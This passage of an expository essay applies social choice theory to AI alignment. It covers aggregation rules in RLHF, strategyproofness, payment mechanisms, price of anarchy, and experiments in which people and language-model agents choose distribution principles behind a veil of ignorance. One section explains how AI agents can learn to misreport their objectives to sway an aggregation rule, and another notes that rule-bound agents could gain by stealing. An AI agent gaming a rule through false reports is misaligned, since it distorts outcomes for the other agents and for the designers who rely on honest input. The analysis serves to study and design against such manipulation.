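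This conclusion is too strong if alignment only requires a reasonable way to settle disagreements. Arrow's theorem shows that every rule based on rankings violates at least one of his conditions, but some violations are worse than others. The idealised standard fit always produces a consistent ranking, satisfies the Pareto condition and has no dictator. It violates independence, so which response wins depends on which responses were sampled. Developers can measure this defect and partly correct it. The Pareto failures that Ge and colleagues found come from the limits of the reward model, and would matter even if Arrow's theorem were false.

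RLHF also doesn't have to rely only on rankings or produce a single ranking. Developers can collect evidence about how much people have at stake, or train a model to choose among responses with specified probabilities. They can let a model answer questions about private matters according to each user's own values, which avoids Sen's conflict unless people also care how the model answers others. Some decisions still need one answer for everyone, such as whether the model should help with a request that could harm a third party. For those, developers have to choose a rule and justify giving up the condition it violates.

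Conitzer and colleagues drew a more constructive lesson in their 2024 position paper, arguing that developers should use social choice theory to decide whose feedback to collect, what form it should take and how to combine it. This is compatible with Mishra's practical recommendations that developers disclose their voting rules and build systems for particular groups of users. Disclosure is useful whether or not universal alignment is possible. Building separate systems reduces disagreement, but the members of each group will still disagree about some things, so each system will need a rule for combining their judgments.

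## When the agents respond: misreporting and equilibrium

An aggregation rule can change the behaviour of the agents it governs. Agents that know how a rule uses their reports may gain by misreporting their objectives, and agents that share resources will adapt their actions to whatever rewards them most. An AI agent can misreport without intending to deceive. If training rewards it for the policy that results from its report, it will tend to learn whichever report produces the policy that scores best on its own objective.

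The equal-range rule, which scales each agent's utilities to run from 0 to 1 before adding them, lets agent C gain by misreporting. If every agent is honest, the rule picks P and C gets 1. If C reports that Q is as good as R, the rule picks Q and C gets 4.

| Reports | P | Q | R | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 2.00 | 1.93 | 1.00 | P |
| C reports that Q is as good as R | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.00 | Q |
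| A also reports that Q is as bad as R | 2.00 | 1.75 | 1.00 | P |

The scaling stops C from claiming that everything matters ten times as much to it, but C can still misreport where Q falls between its best and worst options. A can cancel C's gain by exaggerating in the other direction. The rule then picks P again, but its totals no longer reflect how much A and C value the compromise. If B exaggerates too, each agent is only sorting the policies into good and bad, and the rule just counts the votes for each policy.

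The maximin rule is even easier to exploit, because it protects whoever claims to be worst off. With honest reports it picks R, which gives A 5. If A claims to get only 0.5 from Q and from R, the rule picks P, which now has the highest minimum, at 1, and A gets 12.

In *Multi-Dimensional Matching*, Aldridge (2026) gives a similar example for a mechanism that assigns goods to agents, such as AI shopping assistants. The mechanism ignores the scale of each report, but an agent can still raise its utility from 6.04 to 6.38 by misstating how much it cares about each feature of the goods.

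### Why almost every rule rewards some false report

A rule is strategyproof if no agent can gain by a false report, whatever the others report. Suppose that a rule picks one winner from the agents' rankings, that the agents may have any rankings, and that at least three options can win. Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that such a rule is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, a result now called the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Gibbard's version also covers rules that use utilities or any other kind of report, so collecting richer reports doesn't avoid the problem.

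In the earlier vote on dividing 12 processors, A can gain by misreporting its preference. If the agents vote between X and Y and then between the winner and Z, honest voting leads to Z, which gives A only 2 processors. If A votes for Y in the first round, although it prefers X, Y wins both rounds and A gets 4.

The proof uses Arrow's theorem. Suppose a rule is strategyproof, and one agent changes its report in a way that changes the winner from X to Y. If the first report was honest, the agent must prefer X to Y, or it would have gained from the change. If the second report was honest, the agent must prefer Y to X, or it would gain by changing back. The winner can therefore change from X to Y only if the agent moves Y from below X to above it.

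This lets us build a full ranking from the rule. To compare X and Y, we move both to the top of every agent's ranking without changing their relative order, and see which wins. Changes lower down can't affect the result, so the ranking satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it also satisfies the Pareto condition. It can't contain a cycle, because if we move X, Y and Z to the top together and X wins, X must also beat Y and Z in pairwise comparisons. Arrow's theorem then implies that the ranking has a dictator, whose favourite always wins.

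The theorem has useful exceptions. Majority voting is strategyproof when there are only two options. When preferences are single-peaked, asking each agent for its favourite and choosing the median is also strategyproof. On the cluster, the favourites are P, P and R, so the median is P. C can't change the median, and A could change it only by naming a policy A likes less than P.

### Choosing by lottery

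In 1977 Gibbard extended the result to rules that use chance. Any strategyproof rule of this kind is equivalent to drawing a simpler rule at random, where each simpler rule either depends on only one agent's report or always chooses between the same two options. If the rule must also pick any option that every agent ranks first, it must be a random dictatorship, which draws an agent with probabilities fixed in advance and picks that agent's favourite.

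To see why, consider an agent's chance of getting one of its top two options. A false report must never raise that chance, because an agent that cared about little else would then gain. The same applies to its top option, its top three and so on. If the agent swaps its second and third options, its top option and its top three stay the same. Either ranking could be the honest one, so the swap can't change the agent's chance of getting its top option or one of its top three. It can only move probability between the two swapped options. Gibbard proved that only mixtures of the simpler rules limit every agent's influence in this way.

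On the cluster, a random dictatorship with equal chances picks P two thirds of the time and R otherwise. The agents expect 9.67, 7.67 and 2.33. A coin toss between P and Q would give them 10, 8.5 and 2.5, which is better for all three. Random dictatorship never picks Q, because nobody ranks it first, so it can violate the Pareto condition for lotteries. Its strategyproofness protects only against false reports. If C's owner ran ten copies of C, and every agent, including each copy, had an equal chance of being drawn, the chance of R would rise to 10/12.

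### Honest labels for AI training

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study people who answer comparisons falsely to influence the trained model. They assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that a dishonest person answers as if they had different weights. They show that people can manipulate both MaxMin-RLHF and a method from Zhong and colleagues that maximises average reward. In the worst case, one dishonest person can reduce the average reward under the second method almost to zero by pretending to care strongly about a feature nobody cares about.

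They also prove that with k people, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best average reward. Suppose three people each get a reward of 1 from their own favourite response, 0 from the others' favourites and 0.99 from a compromise. The compromise gives an average reward of 0.99, but any rule that picks one person's favourite gives only 1/3.

Their own method allows a small incentive to lie in return for better results. It estimates each person's weights separately and takes the median weight on each feature. To allow for error in the estimates, it scores each policy by the lowest reward that is plausible given those estimates. Suppose three people give a feature weights of −1, 0.2 and 0.5. The average is −0.1, so a model that maximised average reward would avoid the feature. If the third person claimed a weight of 5, the average would rise to 1.4 and the model would pursue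 the feature, but the median would still be 0.2.

In the same example, the median lowers the total reward even when everyone answers honestly. The model pursues the feature although the first person loses 1 per unit and the other two together gain only 0.7. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the method approaches the best average reward as the numbers of people and comparisons grow, but this can't be true of a large population whose weights are skewed in the same way. They also assume that a policy can vary each feature independently of the others. Under their assumptions, the most anyone can gain by lying is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons per person, so halving it takes about four times as many comparisons.

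Wojtowicz and colleagues set aside the problem of estimating preferences and ask which rules are strategyproof once people have reported their weights. They describe all of these rules in terms of menus. An agent's menu is the set of outcomes it can bring about by changing its own report while everyone else's reports stay fixed. A rule is strategyproof exactly when each agent's honest report always gets it the best outcome on its menu. The equal-range rule fails this test because C's menu contains both P and Q, but its honest report gets it P. This description doesn't provide a list of the rules that pass, and economists still lack such a list even for lotteries over a few options.

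Voting question by question is one family of rules that passes. When the model must choose between two responses, each person's vote goes to the one they prefer, and more votes for a response never make it less likely to be chosen. Exaggerating doesn't help, because only the direction of a preference counts. The family includes majority voting on each question and random dictatorship. More rules are available here than under Gibbard's result, which allows any preferences over outcomes, because Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that utility is a weighted sum of features. The method also needs each question to have only two answers. It wouldn't help with P, Q and R, since a series of votes on pairs would give the agents the same opportunity that A had with the processors.

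Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can match a random dictatorship's average effect on everyone's welfare, exactly or as closely as the developer likes, so the developer doesn't need to train a model for each person and draw one at random. Ordinary RLHF comes close to matching that effect if people answer consistently, the training questions resemble those in use, and the model chooses responses with the probabilities that the fit predicts. RLHF still isn't safe from manipulation in general, because if the developer then trains the model to choose the highest-scoring response, the result is the Borda count described earlier, which rewards false reports.

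Random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best total welfare when a few people care intensely about something and nearly everyone else has a weak preference the other way. Wojtowicz and colleagues found much smaller losses in data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses. However, some of the 2,387 people in the language-model data would have been better off with a model that answered at random than under random dictatorship. The same was true under RLHF and under the rule that maximised total welfare.

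### Making agents pay for their influence

Payments can also make honesty worthwhile. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper, 2025) describes how the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism could govern learning agents. The mechanism chooses the option with the highest total reported value and charges each agent for the loss its participation causes the others.

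Suppose the agents on the cluster hold credits, and each values a credit as much as one unit of its utility. The mechanism picks P. The best policy for B and C would be Q, which gives them a total of 12, while P gives them 10, so A pays 2. B and C pay nothing, because P would still win if either were absent. If C lied to make Q win, it would pay 5, the amount by which A and B together prefer P, and gain only 3 from the change of policy.

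Honesty is best because an agent's utility after payment equals everyone's total minus an amount that its own report can't affect. The agent therefore wants the mechanism to maximise the true total, and an honest report lets the mechanism do that. But the argument requires credits that every agent values, and these reintroduce the common unit that Harsanyi's theorem lacked. The operators also can't just return A's payment to B and C, because those agents might then gain by exaggerating the harm A does them. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical when the agents are people who label training data.

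A designer can avoid all of these drawbacks by reading the agents' reward functions directly, or by punishing false reports as Binmore's outside enforcer would punish a broken agreement. But even a designer who knows every reward function may not control what the agents do.

### The price of anarchy

Suppose two agents each decide whether to share a machine or grab it. Grabbing is better for each of them whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to grab.

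| Outcome | Payoffs | Sum | Sum with the first agent's payoffs tripled | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both share | 3, 3 | 6 | 12 | 9 |
| Only the first grabs | 4, 1 | 5 | 13 | 4 |
| Only the second grabs | 1, 4 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Both grab | 2, 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

The price of anarchy is the welfare of the best outcome divided by the welfare of the worst equilibrium. These payoffs give the ratios from Shilov and colleagues cited at the start: 3/2 for the sum, 13/8 after the tripling and 9/4 for the product.

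Tripling the payoffs also changes which outcome counts as best, because the sum is now highest when the first agent grabs and the second shares. Engineers sometimes choose tolls or reward functions to lower the price of anarchy, so an arbitrary choice of unit could lead them to steer the agents towards an outcome that is worse for the second agent than the equilibrium.

The invariant version of the measure uses the Nash product of gains over a fixed baseline, such as having no machine, so the unit used for each agent's gains cancels out of the ratio. Shilov and colleagues also derive a limit on the loss when each agent chooses one of several machines and gains less as that machine's load rises. At an equilibrium, no agent would gain by moving to the machine it uses in the best outcome. After such a move, that machine's load would be at most its current load plus its load in the best outcome.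 On average across the agents, this sum is at most twice the load in the best outcome.

If gains are inversely proportional to load, doubling the load halves them, so the geometric mean of the agents' gains at an equilibrium is at least half of the best possible. If gains fall with the square of the load, the geometric mean is at least a quarter of the best possible. In general, if gains fall with the pth power of the load, the price of anarchy is at most 2ᵖ. The same limits apply to agents that are still learning, if each does at least as well in the long run as it would have by always choosing any one machine.

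These limits hold only if every agent gains something over the baseline, and they don't show who bears the loss. If the first agent in the table really has three times as much at stake, 13/8 is the more informative ratio. Shilov and colleagues accept this, and argue that fully understanding the loss from letting agents act separately requires comparing their utilities.

### Choosing what to measure

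A designer therefore has to decide how far the agents' utilities can be compared before measuring how well the agents do. Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025), in *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*, turn this into a procedure for engineers who manage systems such as water supplies and roads. The engineer first decides which comparisons between users are justified, then picks a function that uses only those comparisons, and then optimises it or uses it to analyse the system. The available functions are largely those derived earlier: the sum, the Nash product and the worst-off user's cost. If both levels and differences are comparable, the engineer can also combine the average cost with the highest cost.

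The procedure also works in reverse. An engineer who wants to minimise total cost has to find out whether an hour of delay costs every driver the same. Shilov and colleagues warn that people often add costs without asking such questions. This can lead to very long waits for taxis in remote areas and timetables that discriminate against certain kinds of train.

They list self-reported costs, such as customers' declared electricity needs, among the reasons for doubting comparisons. But switching from the sum to the Nash product only partly solves the problem, because agents can still manipulate the product, as we saw earlier.

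*Welfarist Control Design* (2026) proves that if a ranking is continuous and satisfies the Pareto condition and independence, it depends only on each agent's cost under each option. Such a ranking must therefore treat a delay that a driver caused by lying the same as an equal delay caused by bad luck. A designer who wants to hold agents responsible for their reports has to do so outside the welfare function.

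### Evolving rules for a society of agents

Instead of choosing a policy for the agents, a designer can write rules of conduct and see how the agents behave under them. Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, automated the search for such rules. They placed six language-model agents in a simulated world of 36 squares, in two teams that each had to collect materials for a building. Every 10 turns, the simulation eliminated the agent that had contributed least, so only two could survive all 40 turns. They scored each society by

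0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict

with negative scores counted as 0. Productivity is the share of the building work completed, survival is the share of agents left, and conflict measures attacks and thefts. The highest possible score is 0.6, because at most a third of the agents can survive.

A language model revised the rules over 30 rounds, and the search favoured versions that scored well. Kumar and colleagues then compared the best set with three others, using 10 runs of each.

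| Rules | Productivity | Survival | Conflict | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial: sabotage and hoard | 26% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| "Be helpful, harmless and honest" | 30% | 33% | 0% | 0.249 |
| Written by Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% | 33% | 9% | 0.332 |
| Evolved | 91% | 33% | 0% | 0.556 |

The evolved set has seven rules in order of priority. Under the first, agents must deposit useful materials at once, and under another, they must announce only rich finds. Messages and gifts made up 0.9% of the agents' actions under the evolved rules, compared with 62.2% under the helpful, harmless and honest rules, where agents often announced their plans instead of carrying them out. Kumar and colleagues conclude that specific instructions coordinate agents better than general principles do.

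The comparison favours the evolved rules, because the search optimised them for this score in this world. Kumar and colleagues say that Claude knew the objective too, but the prompt they print doesn't mention the score and describes the game as having no explicit winner. The prompt also limits agents to carrying one item, whereas in the description of the simulation they can carry any number. The productivity figure is also puzzling, because 91% of the two buildings would take about 273 units, and the agents have at most 180 turns between them and collect one unit per turn.

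The survival term counts survivors without regard to who they are, although Kumar and colleagues describe it as Rawlsian concern for the worst off. It was the same for every set of rules except the adversarial one, so the scores of the other three sets differ almost entirely because of productivity. The ranking of the evolved, helpful and adversarial rules held for all 27 combinations of weights that Kumar and colleagues tried, which is unsurprising because the evolved rules did at least as well on every term.

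They acknowledge that the world is small and involves only gathering resources, and that the eliminations are artificial. They also gave all six agents the same rules in each run, so the results don't show whether an agent could gain by breaking them. The eliminations give agents a motive to break the rules, since stealing from a rival can save an agent from coming last. A direct test would be to give one agent the adversarial rules and the other five the evolved ones, and see which agents survive.

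## What people and AI agents choose in veil-of-ignorance experiments

Harsanyi predicted that a self-interested chooser behind the veil would maximise average utility, while Rawls predicted that the chooser would protect the worst off. Researchers have tested both predictions by asking people to choose principles before learning their place, and have recently put similar questions to language models.

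### Five students and four principles

In an influential experiment published in 1992, Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer asked 34 groups of five university students to choose a principle for distributing income. Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, describe the procedure. Each group could choose one of four principles:

- maximise the lowest income
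- maximise the average income
- maximise the average while guaranteeing everyone a minimum, or floor
- maximise the average while limiting inequality

The students first worked alone. They ranked the principles, saw which of four income distributions each principle would select, and then chose a principle in each of four practice rounds. After each choice, a random draw put the student in one of five income classes, and the experimenters paid $1 for every $10,000 of income. They also showed the student what the payment would have been under the other principles.

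Each group then discussed the principles for at least five minutes. Its choice had to be unanimous, and the members confirmed it by secret ballot. The choice determined what they earned at higher stakes, but they didn't know which income distributions it would apply to. If they couldn't agree, a random draw settled their payments.

Twenty-three groups chose the highest average with a floor. Two chose the highest average with limited inequality, one chose the highest average alone, and one chose the highest possible floor. The other seven reached no agreement.

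Harsanyi's chooser maximises expected utility, not expected income, so the popularity of the floor principle doesn't refute his view. If the numbers for policies P, Q and R were incomes and utility were the square root of income, his chooser would pick Q, which is also the choice under a floor of 3. To tell the two views apart, an experimenter would need cases in which a slightly higher floor greatly reduces average income.

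The result is awkward for Rawls, since only one group chose to maximise the lowest income. But the floor principle resembles restricted utility, and Rawls conceded that the maximin decision rule couldn't justify rejecting that alternative. His conditions for using the rule also weren't met, because the experiment didn't put anyone's basic liberties at risk and its small payments couldn't make an outcome intolerable.

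The floor principle the groups agreed on doesn't specify how high the floor should be. As with restricted utility, the choice between P, Q and R would depend on that height, so groups that agreed on the principle could have wanted different policies.

### An AI assistant in a harvesting game

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five online studies that recruited 2,508 people and analysed the answers of 2,101. Each participant harvested trees in one of four fields, some with many more trees than others, and could earn a bonus for a larger harvest. Each also chose whether to instruct an AI assistant helping the group to "collect as many trees as possible", which meant helping in the richer fields, or to collect trees for the most disadvantaged players.

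Some participants knew their field when they chose the instruction, and others learned it only afterwards. In most of the studies, computer programs controlled the other three players, but participants believed those players were human.

| Study | People recruited | Design | Odds ratio for helping the disadvantaged | Odds ratio for keeping a costly choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Written description of the harvest | 9.3 | 8.6 |
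| 2 | 890 | Same, with more people | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 | No significant difference |
| 5 | 235 | Charts without descriptions of the principles | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The odds ratios compare people behind the veil with people who knew their field. For example, if half of those who knew their field chose to help the disadvantaged, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that 72% of those behind the veil did. The first study's estimate is very imprecise (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 37.6), so the two larger studies are a better guide to the size of the effect.

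The fifth study labelled the principles only A and B. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people need a verbal description to prompt moral reasoning. Another possibility is that the word "disadvantaged" encourages sympathy. The study was also small enough to have missed a moderate effect, so it doesn't show that the veil works only when the principles are described in words.

Weidinger and colleagues argue that the veil works mainly by making people think about fairness, rather than by making them cautious. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51.2% of the variation in choices behind the veil (measured by Nagelkerke's R²). Attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%, and political orientation for 2.5% or less.

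This comparison favours fairness because attitudes to risk were measured with a general questionnaire, while fairness was measured from people's own explanations of the choice it was supposed to predict. They gave those explanations after choosing and seeing the results, so some may have cited fairness to justify a cautious choice. In the fourth study, people knew they were playing with bots, but the veil still made them more likely to help the disadvantaged. Mentions of fairness again predicted choices better than attitudes to risk did (29.8% compared with 8.9%), although fairness is an odd motive for helping bots.

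Experiments like these can't show which choice is rational, because a majority may choose irrationally. They are better suited to testing Rawls's psychological claim that people could keep an agreement once they knew their place. After lifting the veil, Weidinger and colleagues gave each participant a new field and asked which instruction they would choose for another, hypothetical round. Some participants now had a selfish reason to change their choice.

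In the second study, 66% of the people in this position who had chosen from behind the veil to help the disadvantaged made the same choice again, compared with 30% of those who had made that choice knowing their field. The veil made no such difference among people who had chosen the largest total harvest, as 29% of those behind the veil and 33% of those who had known their field repeated their choice.

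The difference between 66% and 30% may exaggerate how much commitment the veil creates. Someone who knew they had a poor field could choose to help the disadvantaged purely out of self-interest, and would change their mind after moving to a rich field. People behind the veil didn't know which instruction would benefit them, so those who chose to help the disadvantaged probably included more people who already cared about fairness. Even so, about a third of them gave up the principle when only a hypothetical bonus was at stake.

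### The menu affects the result

Most of Weidinger and colleagues' participants behind the veil chose to help the worst off, but only one of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups chose to maximize the lowest income. One likely reason is that Weidinger and colleagues didn't offer a compromise between raising the average and raising the minimum. They recommend testing such compromises in future studies.

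A consistent chooser can produce both patterns. For example, Buchak's risk-weighted chooser with r(p) = p² ranks policy Q first, R second and P third. It picks R if only P and R are available, which looks like support for Rawls, but it picks Q when Q is added. We therefore can't learn which principle people like best from a vote between the two extremes, P and R.

What people choose also depends on the type of decision. *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias in resource allocation during the COVID-19 crisis* (2021) reports two preregistered studies, with 414 and 1,276 participants, on who should receive scarce medical resources. Reasoning behind the veil made people more willing to save younger patients, and older participants went from opposing this to favouring it.

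That is good evidence that the veil can reduce self-serving bias, but it doesn't show which principle people were using. Saving a younger patient usually preserves more years of life, which a utilitarian would favour. But someone who wants to help whoever has lived the fewest years would also save the younger patient.

### Groups of language-model agents

Deck and colleagues repeated Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment with groups of language-model agents. They told the agents to behave like college students and gave them a limited memory. The agents spoke in turn for up to ten rounds by default, wrote private assessments and voted by secret ballot. They received imaginary money instead of cash, and they couldn't propose new principles.

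The main version used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite. The Chinese models were DeepSeek-V3.2 Experimental, ChatGLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-Omni 30B A3B, and the US models were gpt-oss-120B, Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4 Fast. To test the effect of language, Deck and colleagues again used Gemini models, with agent personas in English, Mandarin or Spanish.

| Groups | Highest average with a floor | Highest floor | Highest average | Highest average with limited inequality | No agreement |
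|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 23 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Gemini, main version | 29 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Chinese models | 15 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| US models | 21 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| English personas | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Mandarin personas | 27 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Spanish personas | 17 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 15 |

In the main version, 29 of 33 groups of agents chose the floor principle, compared with 23 of 34 groups of students. Deck and colleagues conclude that the agents were more uniform than the students, but the group choices alone are not strong evidence for this. If the groups were independent, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 8% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. Individual agents' rankings also converged more during discussion than the students' did, which gives the conclusion some further support.

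The differences between AI agents are more striking. The Chinese models split almost evenly between the highest floor and the floor principle. They chose the highest floor 14 times and the US models chose it 4 times, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. The models also differ in size, training and purpose, so nationality may not be the cause. In a cleaner comparison, changing the personas' language from English to Spanish raised the number of groups without an agreement from 4 to 15, although the experiment doesn't show why.

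Agreement among these agents is also weaker evidence than agreement among students. Agents running on one model share the same training, so five of them may repeat a single judgment, whereas five students would each make their own. Deck and colleagues also set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to 0 in a third of the main groups. Correlated reasoning might help such agents cooperate, as Oesterheld argues, but it makes their agreement poor evidence that a principle would persuade anyone who reasons differently.

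Deck and colleagues also didn't test groups that knew their income class, so the agents might have chosen the floor principle even without the veil, perhaps because it is a popular compromise in the text they were trained on. The agents had no real income to lose and were told to act like students, so their choices may reflect what they expect students to choose more than what a self-interested agent would want.

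### Surveys of single models

In *Fairness Behind the Veil*, Dong, Ma and colleagues asked four openly available models to choose a society without knowing whether they would be in its high-income or low-income group.

| Society | High income | Low income | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100,000 | $10,000 | $55,000 |
| B | $60,000 | $30,000 | $45,000 |
| C | $50,000 | $35,000 | $42,500 |
| D | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |

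If both groups are equally likely, maximising expected income leads to A, maximising the expected logarithm of income leads to B, and maximin leads to D. All four models avoided A. Phi4 consistently chose D, while gemma3 and qwen3 favoured B or C.

Another survey casts doubt on the Rawlsian interpretation of Phi4's choices. Each society in this survey had low, moderate or high social mobility, meaning the chance of moving from the low-income group to the high-income one. Phi4 chose D with high mobility in all 100 of its answers, although both groups earn the same in D, so mobility makes no difference there. The model may have chosen attractive descriptions without working out what they implied.

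In a third survey, the models knew their starting position and could move to another society. Mobility was now moderate in B and high in C. Models that started in B chose C in 162 of 193 answers, but those that started in C chose B in 101 of 190. Their preference between the two societies therefore depended on where they started, and the veil is supposed to remove this kind of instability.

How researchers ask the question also affects the answer. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro to divide goods fairly, without a veil. The models rarely minimised inequality when they had to devise an allocation, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently chose the most equal one when they could pick from a list. Choosing the most equal allocation can be wasteful and violate the Pareto condition.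 In one of the paper's examples, the equal allocation gives two people 35 each, while another gives them 45 and 40.

These are older models, but newer ones are also sensitive to what they are asked. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared several models, including GPT-5.6-Terra, with 150 people who had answered the same questions. Each question described four individuals dividing ten items and asked the model or person to judge its own share. When asked whether the share was acceptable, the models whose reasoning the researchers examined often checked whether it was worth at least a quarter of the total or whether they would prefer someone else's share. When asked whether to swap, they mostly considered only their own gain, unless nobody's share was better than theirs.

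The models were also stricter than people. Indivisible items cannot always be allocated in a way that meets an exact standard of fairness. People accepted approximately fair shares about half the time, while the advanced reasoning models almost never did. Han and colleagues warn that if many systems apply the same strict rule, they may all reject agreements that the people they represent would accept. On the cluster, three agents built from such a model could reject a compromise their owners would have been happy with.

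### Agents that debate fairness

In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) studied pairs of agents that debated how to divide hospital resources among eight patients. One agent received documents about an ethical theory, such as utilitarianism or Rawls's theory of justice. The other received either no such guidance or instructions to favour some demographic groups over patients with greater clinical need. The researchers ran 600 three-round debates using Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5. None of the agents could turn out to be a patient, so they weren't choosing for themselves behind a veil.

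Giving an agent an ethical theory didn't reliably make it follow that theory. When agents with Rawlsian documents debated the agent without guidance, they scored 0.668 on the share of needs met for the worst-off patient, while agents with documents on prioritarianism scored 0.743. This measure is crude because it counts a need as met if the patient receives any amount of the resource.

Chaki and colleagues' main results don't establish their conclusion that fairness can emerge from debate. They argue that two agents may reach a joint allocation that is fairer than either would have proposed alone, but they score the two agents' final allocations separately, and these scores often differ widely. In the Rawlsian debates with a biased opponent, for example, the worst-off patient had 0.593 of their needs met under one agent's final allocation and 0.061 under the other's.

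The scores for expected survival are also puzzling. Each patient's chance of survival was a random number between 0 and 1, so even if the agents met every need, the expected number of survivors among eight patients should average about 4, but the reported averages range from about 4.3 to 5.5.

Arrow's theorem doesn't explain the remaining disagreement, although Chaki and colleagues attribute it to the theorem. The theorem applies to rules that use only rankings, while the study's measures compare how fully different patients' needs are met. Two agents can also fail to agree even when an acceptable rule is available.

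### A view from everywhere?

*Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) suggests that language models could approximate the original position differently from Rawls, who tried to achieve impartiality by hiding people's identities. A language model has no class, race or nationality of its own, but it has learned from the writing of people with many identities. Neuman hypothesizes that its judgments might combine their perspectives into a "view from everywhere". The paper is still a draft and reports no data that would test this.

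Neuman acknowledges that a model could sound impartial for other reasons. It might average the opinions in its training data, reproduce the views of the educated, English-speaking institutions that wrote much of that data, or repeat language that developers rewarded during later training. He proposes comparing models before and after this later training, and comparing their choices with no identity, with an assigned identity and behind a veil. He also proposes describing invented groups, such as the Orins, Belans and Taves, then replacing their names with familiar demographic labels while keeping everyone's circumstances the same, to see whether a model's choices change.

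Existing experiments give some reason to doubt that models have a single view from everywhere. Such a view should not depend much on the language of the prompt, yet Spanish personas made agreement far less common in Deck and colleagues' experiment. Lacking a social position also doesn't guarantee impartiality. Hosseini and Khanna found that all four models they tested showed bias when given the role of someone receiving a share, while people's answers did not change significantly.
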